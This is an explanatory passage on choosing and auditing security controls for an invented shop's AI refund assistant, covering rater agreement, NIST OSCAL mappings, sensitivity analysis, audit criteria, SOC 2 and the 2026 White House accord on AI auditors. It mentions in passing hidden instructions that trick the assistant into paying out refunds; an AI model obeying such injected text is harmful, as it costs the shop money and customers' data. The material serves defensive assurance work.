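A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The developer and the consultant had a kappa of 0.4, so they achieved 40% of the agreement possible beyond chance. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) cites guidelines under which a kappa above 0.2 and up to 0.4 is "fair", up to 0.6 "moderate", up to 0.8 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". These labels are only conventions, and the shop's result is on the border between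 "fair" and "moderate". The result is also imprecise because there were only 50 candidates, and an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.15 to 0.65.

Kappa also depends on which candidates the raters receive. If the shop added 50 controls for data-centre buildings, both raters would reject them all. Observed agreement would rise to 0.85, chance agreement to 0.60 and kappa to about 0.63, although the raters would still disagree about the same 15 controls. A team that reports kappa should therefore publish the candidate list and the four counts used in the calculation.

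When raters give scores instead of yes-or-no answers, a weighted kappa counts large differences more heavily than small ones.

### What to do with the disagreements

The shop can learn more from the 15 disputed controls than from the kappa, because it can ask both raters to explain each decision. Suppose the model's vendor would have to operate eight of the ten controls that only the developer included. The rule was to include any control that "protects the assistant", and the consultant took this to mean controls the shop could operate itself. The shop could change the rule to "Include a control only if our own staff can operate it, and list the vendor's controls separately."

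If the developer then excluded those eight, kappa would rise to 0.72 on the same 50 candidates. That figure would overstate how well the new rule works, because the shop wrote the rule to settle those cases. A fair test needs new candidates and preferably a new rater.

Rewording a rule won't settle every dispute. If the consultant misread a control, the shop can correct the answer without changing the rule. If they disagree about how many complaints from honest customers are tolerable, someone with authority has to decide, and the shop should record the losing view as dissent. The shop should report the kappa calculated before these discussions, since people usually agree more after talking.

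High agreement can also mean that both raters made the same mistake. Both might exclude SI-15, on output filtering, because they believe the order database already keeps strangers' addresses from the assistant. If the assistant's account can read every order, both are wrong, but their agreement still raises the kappa. They also can't choose a control that is missing from the candidate list, such as the daily cap on refunds. A team that starts from scratch is more likely to find that gap.

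Outside evidence can also reveal problems with a consensus that agreement among experts would not. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, publishes a ranking of risks to applications built on language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares the experts' ranking with one based on reported incidents. The experts put prompt injection first, with a margin of only one place, but it came 12th by incidents, with a range from 4th to 18th. Misinformation was 13th for the experts and 2nd by incidents. The weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the two rankings may agree no more than they would by chance. The experts may still be right, because victims may not notice or report a successful injection.

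### Saying how two requirements are related

Many disagreements arise when people compare requirements from different frameworks. A crosswalk may link two requirements without showing whether they are the same, one includes the other, or they only concern the same subject. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024, NIST IR 8477) offers several ways to be more precise, including one that uses five relationships from set theory.

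The table applies them to a rule the shop might write, "Log every refund that the AI assistant issues", and compares what each rule requires.

| The shop's rule is | When compared with |
|---|---|
| Equal to | "Keep a record of each refund the AI assistant makes" |
| A subset of | "Log everything the AI assistant does" |
| A superset of | "Log the AI assistant's refunds above $100" |
| Overlapping with | "Log all refunds above $100, whether a person or the AI assistant issues them" |
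| Unrelated to | "Tell customers that they are talking to an AI" |

A reviewer can test these claims. "Subset" is refuted if the shop's rule requires even one thing that the broader rule doesn't. A bare link is much harder to refute, since almost any two rules about logging are related in some way. Two teams can also link the same pair of rules and appear to agree, even if one thinks the rules are equal and the other sees only a small overlap.

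A label such as "subset" or "superset" isn't enough on its own, because the right label can depend on what is being compared. Scarfone and colleagues ask mappers to state whether they are comparing the wording, the meaning or the results of carrying out each requirement. NIST's *OSCAL Control Layer* compares a control that requires TLS, the technology that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website, with one that requires TLS version 1.2 or above. NIST calls the first a subset of the second by wording, because the second adds a condition, but a superset by function, because four versions of TLS would satisfy the first and only two would satisfy the second. Teams that didn't state their basis for comparison could therefore choose opposite labels and both be right.

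Simpler scales lose some of this information. *From Models to Services* (2026) grades whether frameworks cover, partly cover or don't cover certain security goals for AI models offered as a service. For example, NIST's profile for generative AI covers content provenance, partly covers model confidentiality and doesn't cover resource abuse. "Partly" could mean that the framework addresses part of the goal and nothing else, or part of the goal along with other things, so the reader has to consult the explanation.

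Scarfone and colleagues also advise mappers to write down who the mapping is for and how exhaustive it will be, then have other experts review a sample before the main work begins. The shop could turn that review into a small reapplication test by hiding its own answers from the reviewers.

### What a second team can recompute with OSCAL

The Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) is NIST's set of formats for writing catalogues, selections and related documents so that software can process them. NIST's *Open Security Controls Assessment Language* lists XML, JSON and YAML as the file formats. OSCAL uses "profile" more broadly than the Cybersecurity Framework does, to include baselines and overlays. An OSCAL profile contains pointers to the controls in a catalogue rather than copies of them, along with instructions for tailoring the controls.

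NIST's *OSCAL Profile Resolution* describes how software produces the full list of controls. The software imports the chosen controls, merges them into one set, and then modifies them, for example by filling in blanks. The specification is still a draft, but NIST intends every compliant tool to produce the same result from the same files. A tool that can't retrieve one of the catalogues must stop and report an error instead of producing a partial list.

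The shop's profile would select AC-03, AC-06, CM-03 and SC-05 from SP 800-53. By default, it would include none of AC-06's ten enhancements. If the shop also wanted AC-06(07), which covers reviewing privileges, it would have to name that enhancement and could set the review interval to "monthly". A second team could then regenerate the exact list, compare it line by line with its own, or apply the same selection to a newer release of the catalogue and see what changed.

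The second team should work from the copy of the catalogue that the shop keeps with its record, so that both use the same file. One of NIST's examples points to the current copy in an online repository, which NIST may update at any time. Profiles can also select controls by pattern, such as every control whose identifier begins with "ac", so an update could bring in a new access control that nobody at the shop has considered.

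OSCAL has a separate format for mappings, in which authors can record the relationship between two controls, the basis for comparison, their confidence and who was responsible. NIST's *Control Mapping Model v1.2.0 XML Format Reference* warns readers not to infer anything from a missing link, because the authors may never have considered that pair. Authors who have compared two controls and found nothing in common can record "no relationship". Negative answers like this are also needed to measure agreement between teams. If the shop published only the controls it included, nobody could count the ones that both teams had considered and excluded, so nobody could calculate kappa.

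A second team cannot use any of this to judge whether AC-06 was a good choice. If the shop had left it out by mistake, every compliant tool would reproduce the omission.

### Agreement in published work

Hamer and colleagues varied both the methods and the people. They first used four methods to link attack techniques to safeguards: following chains of existing crosswalks, asking a language model, working through MITRE's own list of mitigations, and reading 106 reports on three real attacks. These produced 4,458 candidate links, and the team kept the 251 that at least three methods supported.

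For the 2026 version, two researchers separately judged 437 of the remaining candidates, each supported by the attack reports and another method. They worked from the same descriptions of the techniques and safeguards and disagreed on 26. The team eventually accepted 79 more links that the earlier requirement for three methods to agree had excluded.

Other researchers have measured agreement on classifying AI-related text, a task that requires similar judgements. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examines which of 24 AI risks large companies acknowledge in public documents. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) tests how well language models sort questions from AI benchmarks into the categories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *AspisAI* (2026) presents one researcher's compliance framework and checks some of its links against NIST's official ones.

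| Comparison | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Hamer and colleagues, two researchers | 437 candidate links | Kappa 0.85 |
| Hamer and colleagues, four methods | 4,458 candidate links | Krippendorff's alpha 0.1 |
| Hamer and colleagues, GPT-4o mini and the researchers' agreed answers | 150 pairs of techniques and safeguards | 82% the same |
| Saeri and colleagues, people with each other, on whether a risk is present | Documents from 200 companies | Kappa 0.43 to 0.72 |
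| Saeri and colleagues, a language model with people, on the same question | Documents from 200 companies | Kappa 0.64 to 0.88 |
| *Bench-2-CoP*, Gemini 2.5 Flash and experts | Benchmark questions | Kappa 0.75 for capabilities, 0.82 for propensities |
| *AspisAI*, the researcher's links and NIST's | 7 links | 4 the same |

Krippendorff's alpha resembles kappa but can handle more than two raters. The gap between 0.1 and 0.85 suggests that the choice of method can matter far more than who applies it, although the two figures come from different sets of candidates. A team that reports only the agreement among its own members may therefore greatly overestimate how often an independent team would reach the same result.

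In the company documents, agreement between the language model and people ranged higher than agreement between people. This may mean that the model applied the definitions more consistently, but it doesn't show that the model was right when it disagreed with a person. Deciding which risk a text referred to was harder. Two people's choices had an overlap of 0.48 to 0.64, measured as the number of risks both chose divided by the number either chose. The overlap between the model and a person was 0.51 to 0.76.

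GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are well behind current models. Researchers picked them after comparing several models on the same test material, which may inflate their scores. GPT-4.1, for example, had kappas of 0.67 and 0.74 in *Bench-2-CoP*. A newer model may do better, but a team still needs to test any model on the team's own task, as the MIT scan of mitigations found. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026) recommends measuring a model's agreement with expert analysts before using its answers, and keeps the experts' labels separate from software-generated ones.

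The *AspisAI* result shows why someone should also examine the mismatches. The researcher doesn't count the three differing links as errors, because each led to a control in the same ISO family as NIST's choice. But controls in the same family can serve different purposes, as AC-03 and AC-06 do for the shop.

Mistakes in identifying attacks can lead to mistakes in the final list of controls. *Beyond Single Reports* (2026) uses software to identify attack techniques in incident reports, derives controls from them, and compares these with controls derived from techniques that people identified. It counts missed and unnecessary controls separately. The shop should also count these separately when it compares two selections.

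### Turning evidence into repeatable decisions

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) leaves less to individual judgement. An assessor inspects specified files and scores each control from 0 to 3 against a written scale. For limits on how often people can send requests, for instance, 0 means no limit, 1 a fixed limit, 2 a separate limit for each customer organisation, and 3 a limit that adapts to conditions.

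Software then combines the scores. The designers of the rules have divided the controls behind each mitigation into mandatory ones, which an organisation can't replace, and compensating ones, which can stand in for each other:

mitigation strength = min(weakest mandatory control, strongest compensating control)

If the mandatory controls score 3 and 1 and the compensating ones 0 and 2, the strength is 1. The software uses these strengths to rate how feasible each attack is, from 0 to 3. An attack gets the highest rating if any of its core mitigations has a strength of 0. Anyone can trace a rating back through the rules to the files, and a numbered policy file contains the scales and mappings the software used.

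Huang and colleagues applied this to five open-source AI projects and 54 attack techniques from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI. They also ran 302 formal checks that cover every possible combination of scores. These confirmed, among other things, that the software always gives a rating and never rates an attack as more feasible because a control improved. The checks show that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules describe real attacks correctly.

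The scores still depend on the assessor's judgement. When two people scored 15 controls on two of the projects, they gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases, for a kappa of 0.41. In all but one of the 12 disagreements, the scores were one level apart, so the weighted kappa was higher, at 0.58 or 0.73 depending on the weights. Many of the disagreements arose where a project's documents described a practice but no file showed that anyone enforced it.

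Huang and colleagues had both assessors look again at the disputed evidence and kept the lower score if the evidence was still ambiguous. But the published baseline scores match the first assessor's in all 30 cases, including five where the second assessor scored lower. Perhaps looking again settled all five in the first assessor's favour, but readers can't tell whether it did.

They also argue that such small differences are unlikely to change the results much. That may be too optimistic, because seven of the 12 disagreements were between zero and a higher score, and a single zero can give an attack the highest rating. They could check this by running the second assessor's scores through the same software.

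A repeatable result can still be wrong. Huang and colleagues scored only 15 of the framework's 62 controls, because public files contain little evidence of the rest. Even among those 15, a project with an excellent but private plan for handling incidents would score zero for it every time. A rule could also score projects too high every time, for example by awarding full marks for any configuration file, whatever the file allowed.

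### Finding out which choices survive

Sensitivity analysis means changing the rules and estimates that someone chose for a selection and seeing whether the result changes too. Huang and colleagues kept their scores fixed and tried two alternatives to their original rules. The permissive version let any relevant control stand in for any other, and the strict version made every relevant control mandatory.

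Huang and colleagues compared a summary index of risk before and after hypothetically strengthening up to eight controls in each project. The index fell by 7% to 18% under the original rules and by 10% to 23% under the permissive ones, and the five projects stayed in the same order. Under the strict rules, strengthening controls made no difference to the index. Every project had the worst possible score, 324, both before and after, because one weak control was enough to cancel the improvements. They suggest that rules may be too strict if more than about 90% of attacks get the highest rating in most of a small set of test projects.

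The shop can do the same with its estimates. The next table uses the invented figures from its record, including the tested figure of 66% for AC-06. Dollar amounts are in thousands per year. In each row, the shop changes one assumption and finds the affordable set of controls that saves the most after subtracting their cost.

| Assumption changed | Best set |
|---|---|
| None | AC-03, AC-06, CM-03, SC-05 |
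| Budget falls from 150 to 120 | AC-03, AC-06, SC-05 |
| Every control costs a quarter more | AC-03, AC-06, SC-05 |
| Expected knowledge-base loss is 40, not 100 | AC-03, AC-06, SC-05 |
| Expected loss from data leaks is 75, not 150 | AC-03, AC-06, CM-03, SC-05 |
| AC-06 removes 40% of refund loss, not 66% | AC-03, CM-03, SC-05, SI-10 |

AC-03 and SC-05 are still selected under all five changes. AC-06 drops out only when its effect falls below the threshold the shop has already recorded. CM-03, on reviewing changes, drops out in three of the five rows. The shop can still adopt it, but should describe it as a choice that depends on the budget, the prices and the estimated loss from false knowledge-base entries.

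Changing one assumption at a time can miss the effect of changes that happen together. AC-03 stays in the best set if either controls cost a quarter more or the expected loss from data leaks halves. But if both happen, AC-03 would cost 62.5 and prevent only 60 in losses, so the best set becomes AC-06, CM-03 and SC-05. The shop should also test pairs of changes that could plausibly occur together.

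The shop should choose the changes before seeing the results, or it may be tempted to pick ones that keep its favourite controls. A second team could suggest the ranges without knowing which controls the shop had chosen. If that team thought leaks might cost only 50 a year, AC-03 would drop out even at its original price, and the shop would need better evidence about leaks before calling AC-03 a safe choice.

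## How reviewers and auditors judge a selection

A second team that repeats the selection can tell the organization where its choices depend on its own assumptions. Others may judge the selection without repeating it, and their conclusions depend on the question they ask.

| Reviewer | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A journal's peer reviewer | Does the evidence support the paper's claims, and does the paper add anything new? | Advice to the editor |
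| An expert commenting on a draft standard | Would this work in organisations like mine, and what has the publisher left out? | Comments that the publisher may overrule |
| An auditor | Does this organisation meet these criteria? | A report or certificate |
| A regulator's examiner | Does this organisation manage its risks well enough, and what should it change? | Findings that the organisation has to answer |

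If the shop wrote a paper about its selection, a peer reviewer could recommend publication without seeing the assistant. An auditor could confirm that the refund limits work without asking whether the input-checking control, SI-10, would have been a better choice. A customer who hears of an "independent review" still needs to ask who did it and what they were looking for.

### What makes a criterion suitable

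Auditors judge an organisation against criteria, and their professional standards set tests for those criteria. The attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) require criteria to be relevant, objective, measurable and complete.

Suppose an auditor checks the assistant against one of two written controls. The first is the shop's version of AC-06, least privilege: "The assistant's refund account can act only on the signed-in customer's orders and can pay only the card used for the purchase." The second comes from an imaginary company policy: "We take appropriate steps to ensure that our AI agents act responsibly."

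| Test | What it requires | The refund limit | "Appropriate steps" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The criterion bears on what readers of the report have to decide | Passes. Readers want to know whether a thief could redirect a refund | Doubtful. "Responsibly" might mean refunds, manners or electricity use |
| Objectivity | It is free from bias | Passes. The shop can't improve its result by redefining a word | Fails. The company decides which steps are appropriate |
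| Measurability | It allows reasonably consistent measurement | Passes. Two auditors can each request a refund on someone else's order | Fails. Two auditors could easily disagree |
| Completeness | It leaves out nothing that could change the readers' decisions | Depends on what the shop claims | Impossible to judge |

The refund limit is enough to support the claim that customers can't get refunds on other people's orders, but not the broader claim that "our refunds are secure". A customer could still talk the assistant into refunding their own order without returning the goods. The auditor would have to ask the shop to narrow its claim or add more criteria.

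ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work beyond the audit of past accounts, has a similar list: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. Neutrality corresponds to the AICPA's objectivity, and reliability to its measurability, which Cohen's kappa helps to quantify. Understandability is not a separate item among the AICPA's four. A criterion such as "attack success rate below 5%" would fail on understandability if the shop's managers took it to mean that 95% of thieves get caught, even if specialists could measure it.

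A criterion can pass most of these tests without being demanding. For example, "The refund account has a password of at least eight characters" is unbiased and easy to measure. An auditor could challenge only its relevance or completeness, and would need to know what the readers are worried about to do that.

### Testing whole frameworks for gaps

Completeness is the hardest quality to check because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. Some researchers check whole frameworks for gaps by comparing each one with a list of risks or requirements it should cover.

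In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), Madhavan and colleagues examined NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, and ALTAI, a self-assessment list from an EU expert group. They recorded 136 concerns and scored them with measures of severity, exposure to attack, the share of risks left unaddressed, and root causes. By their count, NIST's framework did not address 69.23% of the risks they identified, and the UK toolkit left 80% of the high-risk concerns unresolved.

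The decimals make the first figure, 69.23%, look more exact than it is. It represents nine of 13 concerns, so reclassifying just one would change it by almost eight percentage points. The comparison is also of limited relevance because none of the three documents is a catalogue of security controls. NIST's framework describes outcomes for managing risk, and ALTAI is a questionnaire. The gaps are a fair warning to anyone who treats these documents as a complete security programme, but a weaker criticism of the documents themselves, which were written for other purposes.

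Reviews that identify gaps in AI control catalogues would be more convincing if they checked those gaps with organisations that use the catalogues. In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens and colleagues did this for standards outside AI. They found 148 issues in standards for US tax data, card payments and the electric grid, then asked experts at organisations that use the standards about 49 of them. The experts confirmed 36 in their own environments and thought another ten could plausibly occur elsewhere.

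In *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*, Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in AI assessment tools. They wrote 11 requirements for the software behind regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised environments where a company can test an AI system with a regulator before putting it on the market. Every EU country must have one by August 2027. The team rated six existing tools or approaches against the requirements. AI Verify, a Singaporean testing toolkit, came closest in purpose, but they found no documented way for it to combine results from arbitrary outside tools.

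The team also rated a seventh product, its own Configurator. Eight of the 11 requirements come at least partly from the AI Act's articles on sandboxes, but four draw on the team's experience as testers, and one rules out any tool that prescribes a fixed set of tests. That list was likely to favour a configurable product. Buscemi and colleagues do publish the origin of each requirement and describe their ratings of their own product as conservative. They relied on public documentation, so a rival tool with a useful but undocumented feature could have been rated too low.

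### Suitable criteria, sound design and working controls

A company that announces it has "passed an audit" may be combining three separate findings, and it could fail on any one of them while doing well on the others.

| Finding | Question | How the shop could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The criteria are suitable | Is the auditor measuring the right thing, and can anyone measure it consistently? | The shop asks the auditor to confirm only that the refund account has a password |
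| The control is well designed | Would it do its job if it worked as described? | The payment software compares the order with a customer number typed into the chat, which a thief can change |
| The control operated as described | Did it work that way for the whole period? | A developer switches off the comparison before a weekend sale and forgets about it until Tuesday |

The AICPA's SOC 2 examinations, which many software companies commission to reassure their customers, produce two types of report. A Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on a given date, so a buyer cannot take it as proof that the controls have been working. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months.

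Auditors often test operation on a sample. Suppose an auditor picks 25 refunds at random from the past six months, and all 25 respected the limits. To find how many other refunds could have broken them, the auditor can look for the failure rate p at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)²⁵ = 0.05

The upper limit on the failure rate is about 11%, so the auditor can't rule out a rate of one refund in ten. Lowering that limit to 1% would take a sample of 299 refunds with no failures.

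Automated controls can need less sampling. If the payment software makes the same comparison for every refund, one careful test can stand for all the refunds made while that code was running, as long as the auditor confirms that nobody changed it. The shop's change-review records under CM-03 would then be part of the evidence for AC-06. This shortcut doesn't work for the language model, because the same trick may fail once and succeed later.

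A control can also operate as written while the shop keeps losing money. In the shop's laboratory test, 51 attacks obtained a wrongful refund despite the limits. If all 51 involved the attackers' own orders, the limits operated as written. An auditor could then report no exceptions even though the shop would still expect to lose $68,000 a year.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have internal controls to monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check those controls, and an independent external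 auditor or evaluator should assess whether they work. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five commitments by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic:

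| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

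A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it has the standards for the auditor to use. This would be awkward for an accountant because, under both the AICPA's standards and ISAE 3000, practitioners should establish that the criteria are suitable before they accept an engagement. But the accord also allows an "evaluator", who might not work under either.

The order of the dates need not do much harm. As Stan points out, nobody has set a deadline for the audits, so an auditor could spend January planning and start testing in February. An auditor who arrives early could also warn a company if a draft standard is too vague to test. But an auditor who helps write the standards would later be judging work that is partly their own. A company could limit this problem by having the auditor comment on whether each standard is testable and leaving the decisions to its own staff.

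Who writes the standards seems to matter more than when they are written. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the White House described the standards as "minimum internal standards for internal controls". If each company writes its own, six auditors could report full compliance with six quite different sets of requirements, and a company that set low standards would meet them more easily.

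Desai (2026), who runs a firm that could do the audits, objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. An assessor might have helped design the controls under review, or might agree to leave a major risk out of scope, and customers could then mistake a narrow report for a broad endorsement. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent checks on the quality of assessments.

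Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so stricter rules on who may audit could bring it business and keep out cheaper competitors. The head of another kind of firm might have put more weight on cost. The gaps Desai describes are still real, and anyone can confirm them by looking for a definition of an auditor in the accord's commitments. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor similarly argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

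People have also questioned evaluators' independence for reasons other than money. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported before the signing that some outside evaluators had been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have funded much of the research on AI risk. An accounting firm with no such ties may know less about how advanced models misbehave. Rules on qualifications would have to address both problems. Desai accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess a whole AI system.

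The government and the companies have offered only partial answers. According to Mascellino, Trump called the accord morally binding at the signing and said that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and the accord leaves open whether its measures will become law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the layers of auditing and the need for public confidence. That was five weeks before Desai's article, and the December dates came four weeks after it. None of the five commitments concerns an auditor's qualifications or independence.

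A company that hires a lenient auditor may regret it if prosecutors later investigate. The US Justice Department has announced guidance for prosecutors who assess compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Officials highlighted independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026).

### SOC 2, AIUC-1 and bank examiners

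Existing schemes settle some questions that the accord leaves open. In a SOC 2 examination, a firm of certified public accountants compares a company's controls with the AICPA's published criteria, which fall into the categories of security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Examinations normally cover security, and the company decides whether to add the other four. It also selects the controls to meet the criteria. The auditor can find those controls inadequate, but two companies with clean reports may have chosen quite different ones.

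If the model's vendor gave the shop a SOC 2 report, the shop should check which categories it covers and which controls the vendor expects customers to operate. A vendor might reasonably assume that its customers restrict what their assistants can do with money. A shop that didn't read that part of the report could wrongly believe that the vendor handles AC-06.

The AICPA and AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents, recently announced a joint offering that pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2. Desai describes it as combining established assurance practice and technical tests of agents, with new tests every quarter. The two schemes fit together fairly well because AIUC-1 deliberately leaves many security controls to other standards. Whether a SOC 2 examination fills those gaps depends on which controls the examined company selected.

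For the shop, a SOC 2 report would be useful evidence about the vendor's staff and servers, but a technical test would better show whether a customer can trick the assistant into paying out. Quarterly testing also suits a system whose behaviour can change suddenly, though if the vendor replaced the model a week after a test, a new weakness could go unnoticed for nearly three months.

Bank examiners have more discretion than either kind of assessor. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a framework for examining how banks use AI. It has 16 components grouped under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The components supplement examiners' existing work in areas such as cybersecurity, privacy and outside suppliers. Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category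 of risk, and they can adjust their work to the bank's size and complexity.

The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure or misuse increase. A bank may classify a system by those consequences, by how much authority the bank gives the system and by how closely people supervise it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. If a bank ran an assistant like the shop's, an examiner should pay more attention to its power to issue refunds than to how clever its replies are.

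The OCC presents the 16 components as illustrations for examiners to use with judgement, so a bank can't establish that it has passed by working through them. This makes the framework hard to game but also less measurable in the AICPA's sense, since two examiners could ask for different things at similar banks. Banks have less influence over the result than companies that commission an audit, because a bank doesn't choose its examiner or negotiate what the examiner may look at.

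### Who should choose the controls to be assessed

A company that can't alter an assessor's findings may still influence them by choosing what to test. Buscemi and colleagues encountered this problem when designing their sandbox software, in which people assemble an assessment for each AI system from a catalogue of tests and control checklists. In the engagements they envisage, a technical tester selects the items in consultation with the company, and the regulator can impose a minimum set.

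A company has an evident conflict of interest wherever it influences the selection, because an assessment can look favourable "through omission rather than misreporting". For example, a shop could steer a tester towards request floods and away from hidden instructions. Every result in the report could then be true, while hidden instructions could still be causing the shop's AI assistant to hand out refunds.

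The proposed remedy is to record the selection in a tamper-evident log and reproduce it in the final report, so that a regulator could see what the tester left out. The proposal doesn't settle whether the company, the tester or the regulator should have the final decision, and treats this as a question for governance rather than software.

The remedy has had only a limited trial, a pilot in which the team assessed an Italian start-up's assistant, which helps organisations write data protection assessments. The team found weaknesses using a standard benchmark of attacks, the start-up added safeguards, and the assistant did better on a second run. The organisers appended the pilot's report to their official one. But the team used only two sets of tests, one of which it had built for the occasion, and the pilot produced no audit logs. The pilot is encouraging evidence that assessments can improve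 a product, but it didn't test the protection against omissions.

A regulator reading the report can also compare the selection only with the tests in the catalogue. At the time of the paper, the catalogue held ten sets of tests, all vetted by the project team. Buscemi and colleagues plan to admit outside contributions and give a badge to those that pass a published checklist. They haven't decided whether an official body should also confirm that a test addresses the legal requirement it is labelled with. Without that check, a company could pick a test that is labelled with a legal requirement but measures something else.

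Giving any one party the whole decision has drawbacks. The company knows its system best but has the most to gain from an easy test. A regulator has no such interest but may not know that the assistant reads suppliers' product notes. A workable division would have the regulator set the minimum, the tester add whatever the system's particular features require, and the company propose removals in writing. The tester would record a reason for accepting or refusing each removal, much as the shop does for SI-10.

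### Ten checks on the shop's record

The shop can ask an outsider to review its selection record, even though a regulator is unlikely to examine its AI assistant. In this invented example, the reviewer spends two days on ten checks.

| Check | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope: think of an attack and see whether the record covers it | An employee who plants a false returns policy is out of scope, because the shop excluded dishonest staff. The record is clear, though the owner may want to reconsider |
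| 2. Assumptions: ask for proof of the one that matters most | The shop relies on the vendor to protect the model from tampering. Nobody has asked the vendor for evidence |
| 3. Sources: look for anything published since the search | The shop has logged NIST's November draft on attacks against agents but has not finished comparing those attacks with its controls |
| 4. Baseline: account for every control in it | The record has entries for five controls. The moderate baseline, which the shop says it adopted, has hundreds |
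| 5. Missing candidates: start from the worst harm and work backwards | The shop never estimated the cost or benefit of a daily cap on refunds |
| 6. Wording: apply the four tests for criteria | AC-06 passes. CM-03 requires staff to review "significant" edits to the knowledge base, and nobody has defined the word |
| 7. Evidence: redo a calculation and ask who produced the data | The $68,000 in remaining refund losses is correct on the shop's figures. The shop's own staff wrote the 200 test attacks |
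| 8. Design: try to get round a control | The reviewer signs in as one customer and asks for another's address. The database refuses, because it checks the customer's access and not the assistant's |
| 9. Operation: sample what happened over a period | The refund limits have been running for only a few weeks, so the reviewer reports on their design and postpones any finding on operation |
| 10. Interests and dissent: compare the decision with what the decision-maker stood to lose | The head of operations rejected SI-10 and would have overspent by adopting it. The lead developer proposed a test that could settle the matter, but nobody has run it |

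The reviewer can do most of the first seven checks at a desk with the record and the published catalogues. The others require access to the system, its logs and the people who made the decisions. The desk checks take less effort and should come first, because there is little point in sampling 299 refunds under a control whose wording has to change.

The fourth finding is the most urgent. The shop can reject the data-centre controls as a group, but the baseline also includes controls on staff accounts, backups and incident response, and the record doesn't show that anyone considered whether the shop already has them. If it does, adding a few lines on each group and a reference to the evidence will resolve the finding. Otherwise, the estimates for the assistant depend on protections that may not exist.

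The missing cap on refunds is a less serious gap than it looks. Suppose the cap would cost $5,000 a year and prevent a quarter of the refund loss that the other controls leave. Added to the current four controls, it would save another $17,000. But the shop has already spent its whole $150,000 budget, and dropping any of the four to make room for the cap would increase losses by more than the cap would save. The reviewer should therefore keep the four controls and ask the head of operations for another $5,000.

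## What published documentation can show outsiders

The shop's reviewer could sign in to the assistant and try to get a stranger's address out of it, but most outsiders can't. A customer deciding whether to trust the shop, or a business considering buying a similar assistant, has only what the shop chooses to publish, such as the name of the catalogue it used, a summary of its selection record, a completed questionnaire or a page from an auditor.

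### Four claims that are easy to confuse

| Claim | What it means at the shop | What the shop could publish to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gave reasons | The shop wrote down why it adopted AC-06, least privilege | The selection record, or a Statement of Applicability with its justifications |
| The reasons are sound | Hidden instructions are a serious threat to refunds, and AC-06 is worth its price | The evidence and calculations, or a review by someone who has examined them |
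| The controls exist | The payment software contains the refund limits | An auditor's report that covers this control |
| The controls work | The limits stayed on all year, and thieves got less money | An auditor's report on a whole period, plus test results and loss figures |

The shop's own record is better evidence for these claims than a published catalogue, which supports none of them about a particular organisation. Anyone who reads the entry for AC-06 can see that the shop gave reasons, and can test some of them by redoing the arithmetic. Readers have to trust the shop on the last two claims, because its own staff ran the test in which successful attacks fell by 66%.

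A conclusion can also be right even when the published reasons for it are poor. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, reviewed part of the AI developer Anthropic's February 2026 report on the dangers of its own models. Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, but METR thought the survey had too few respondents and questions that were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

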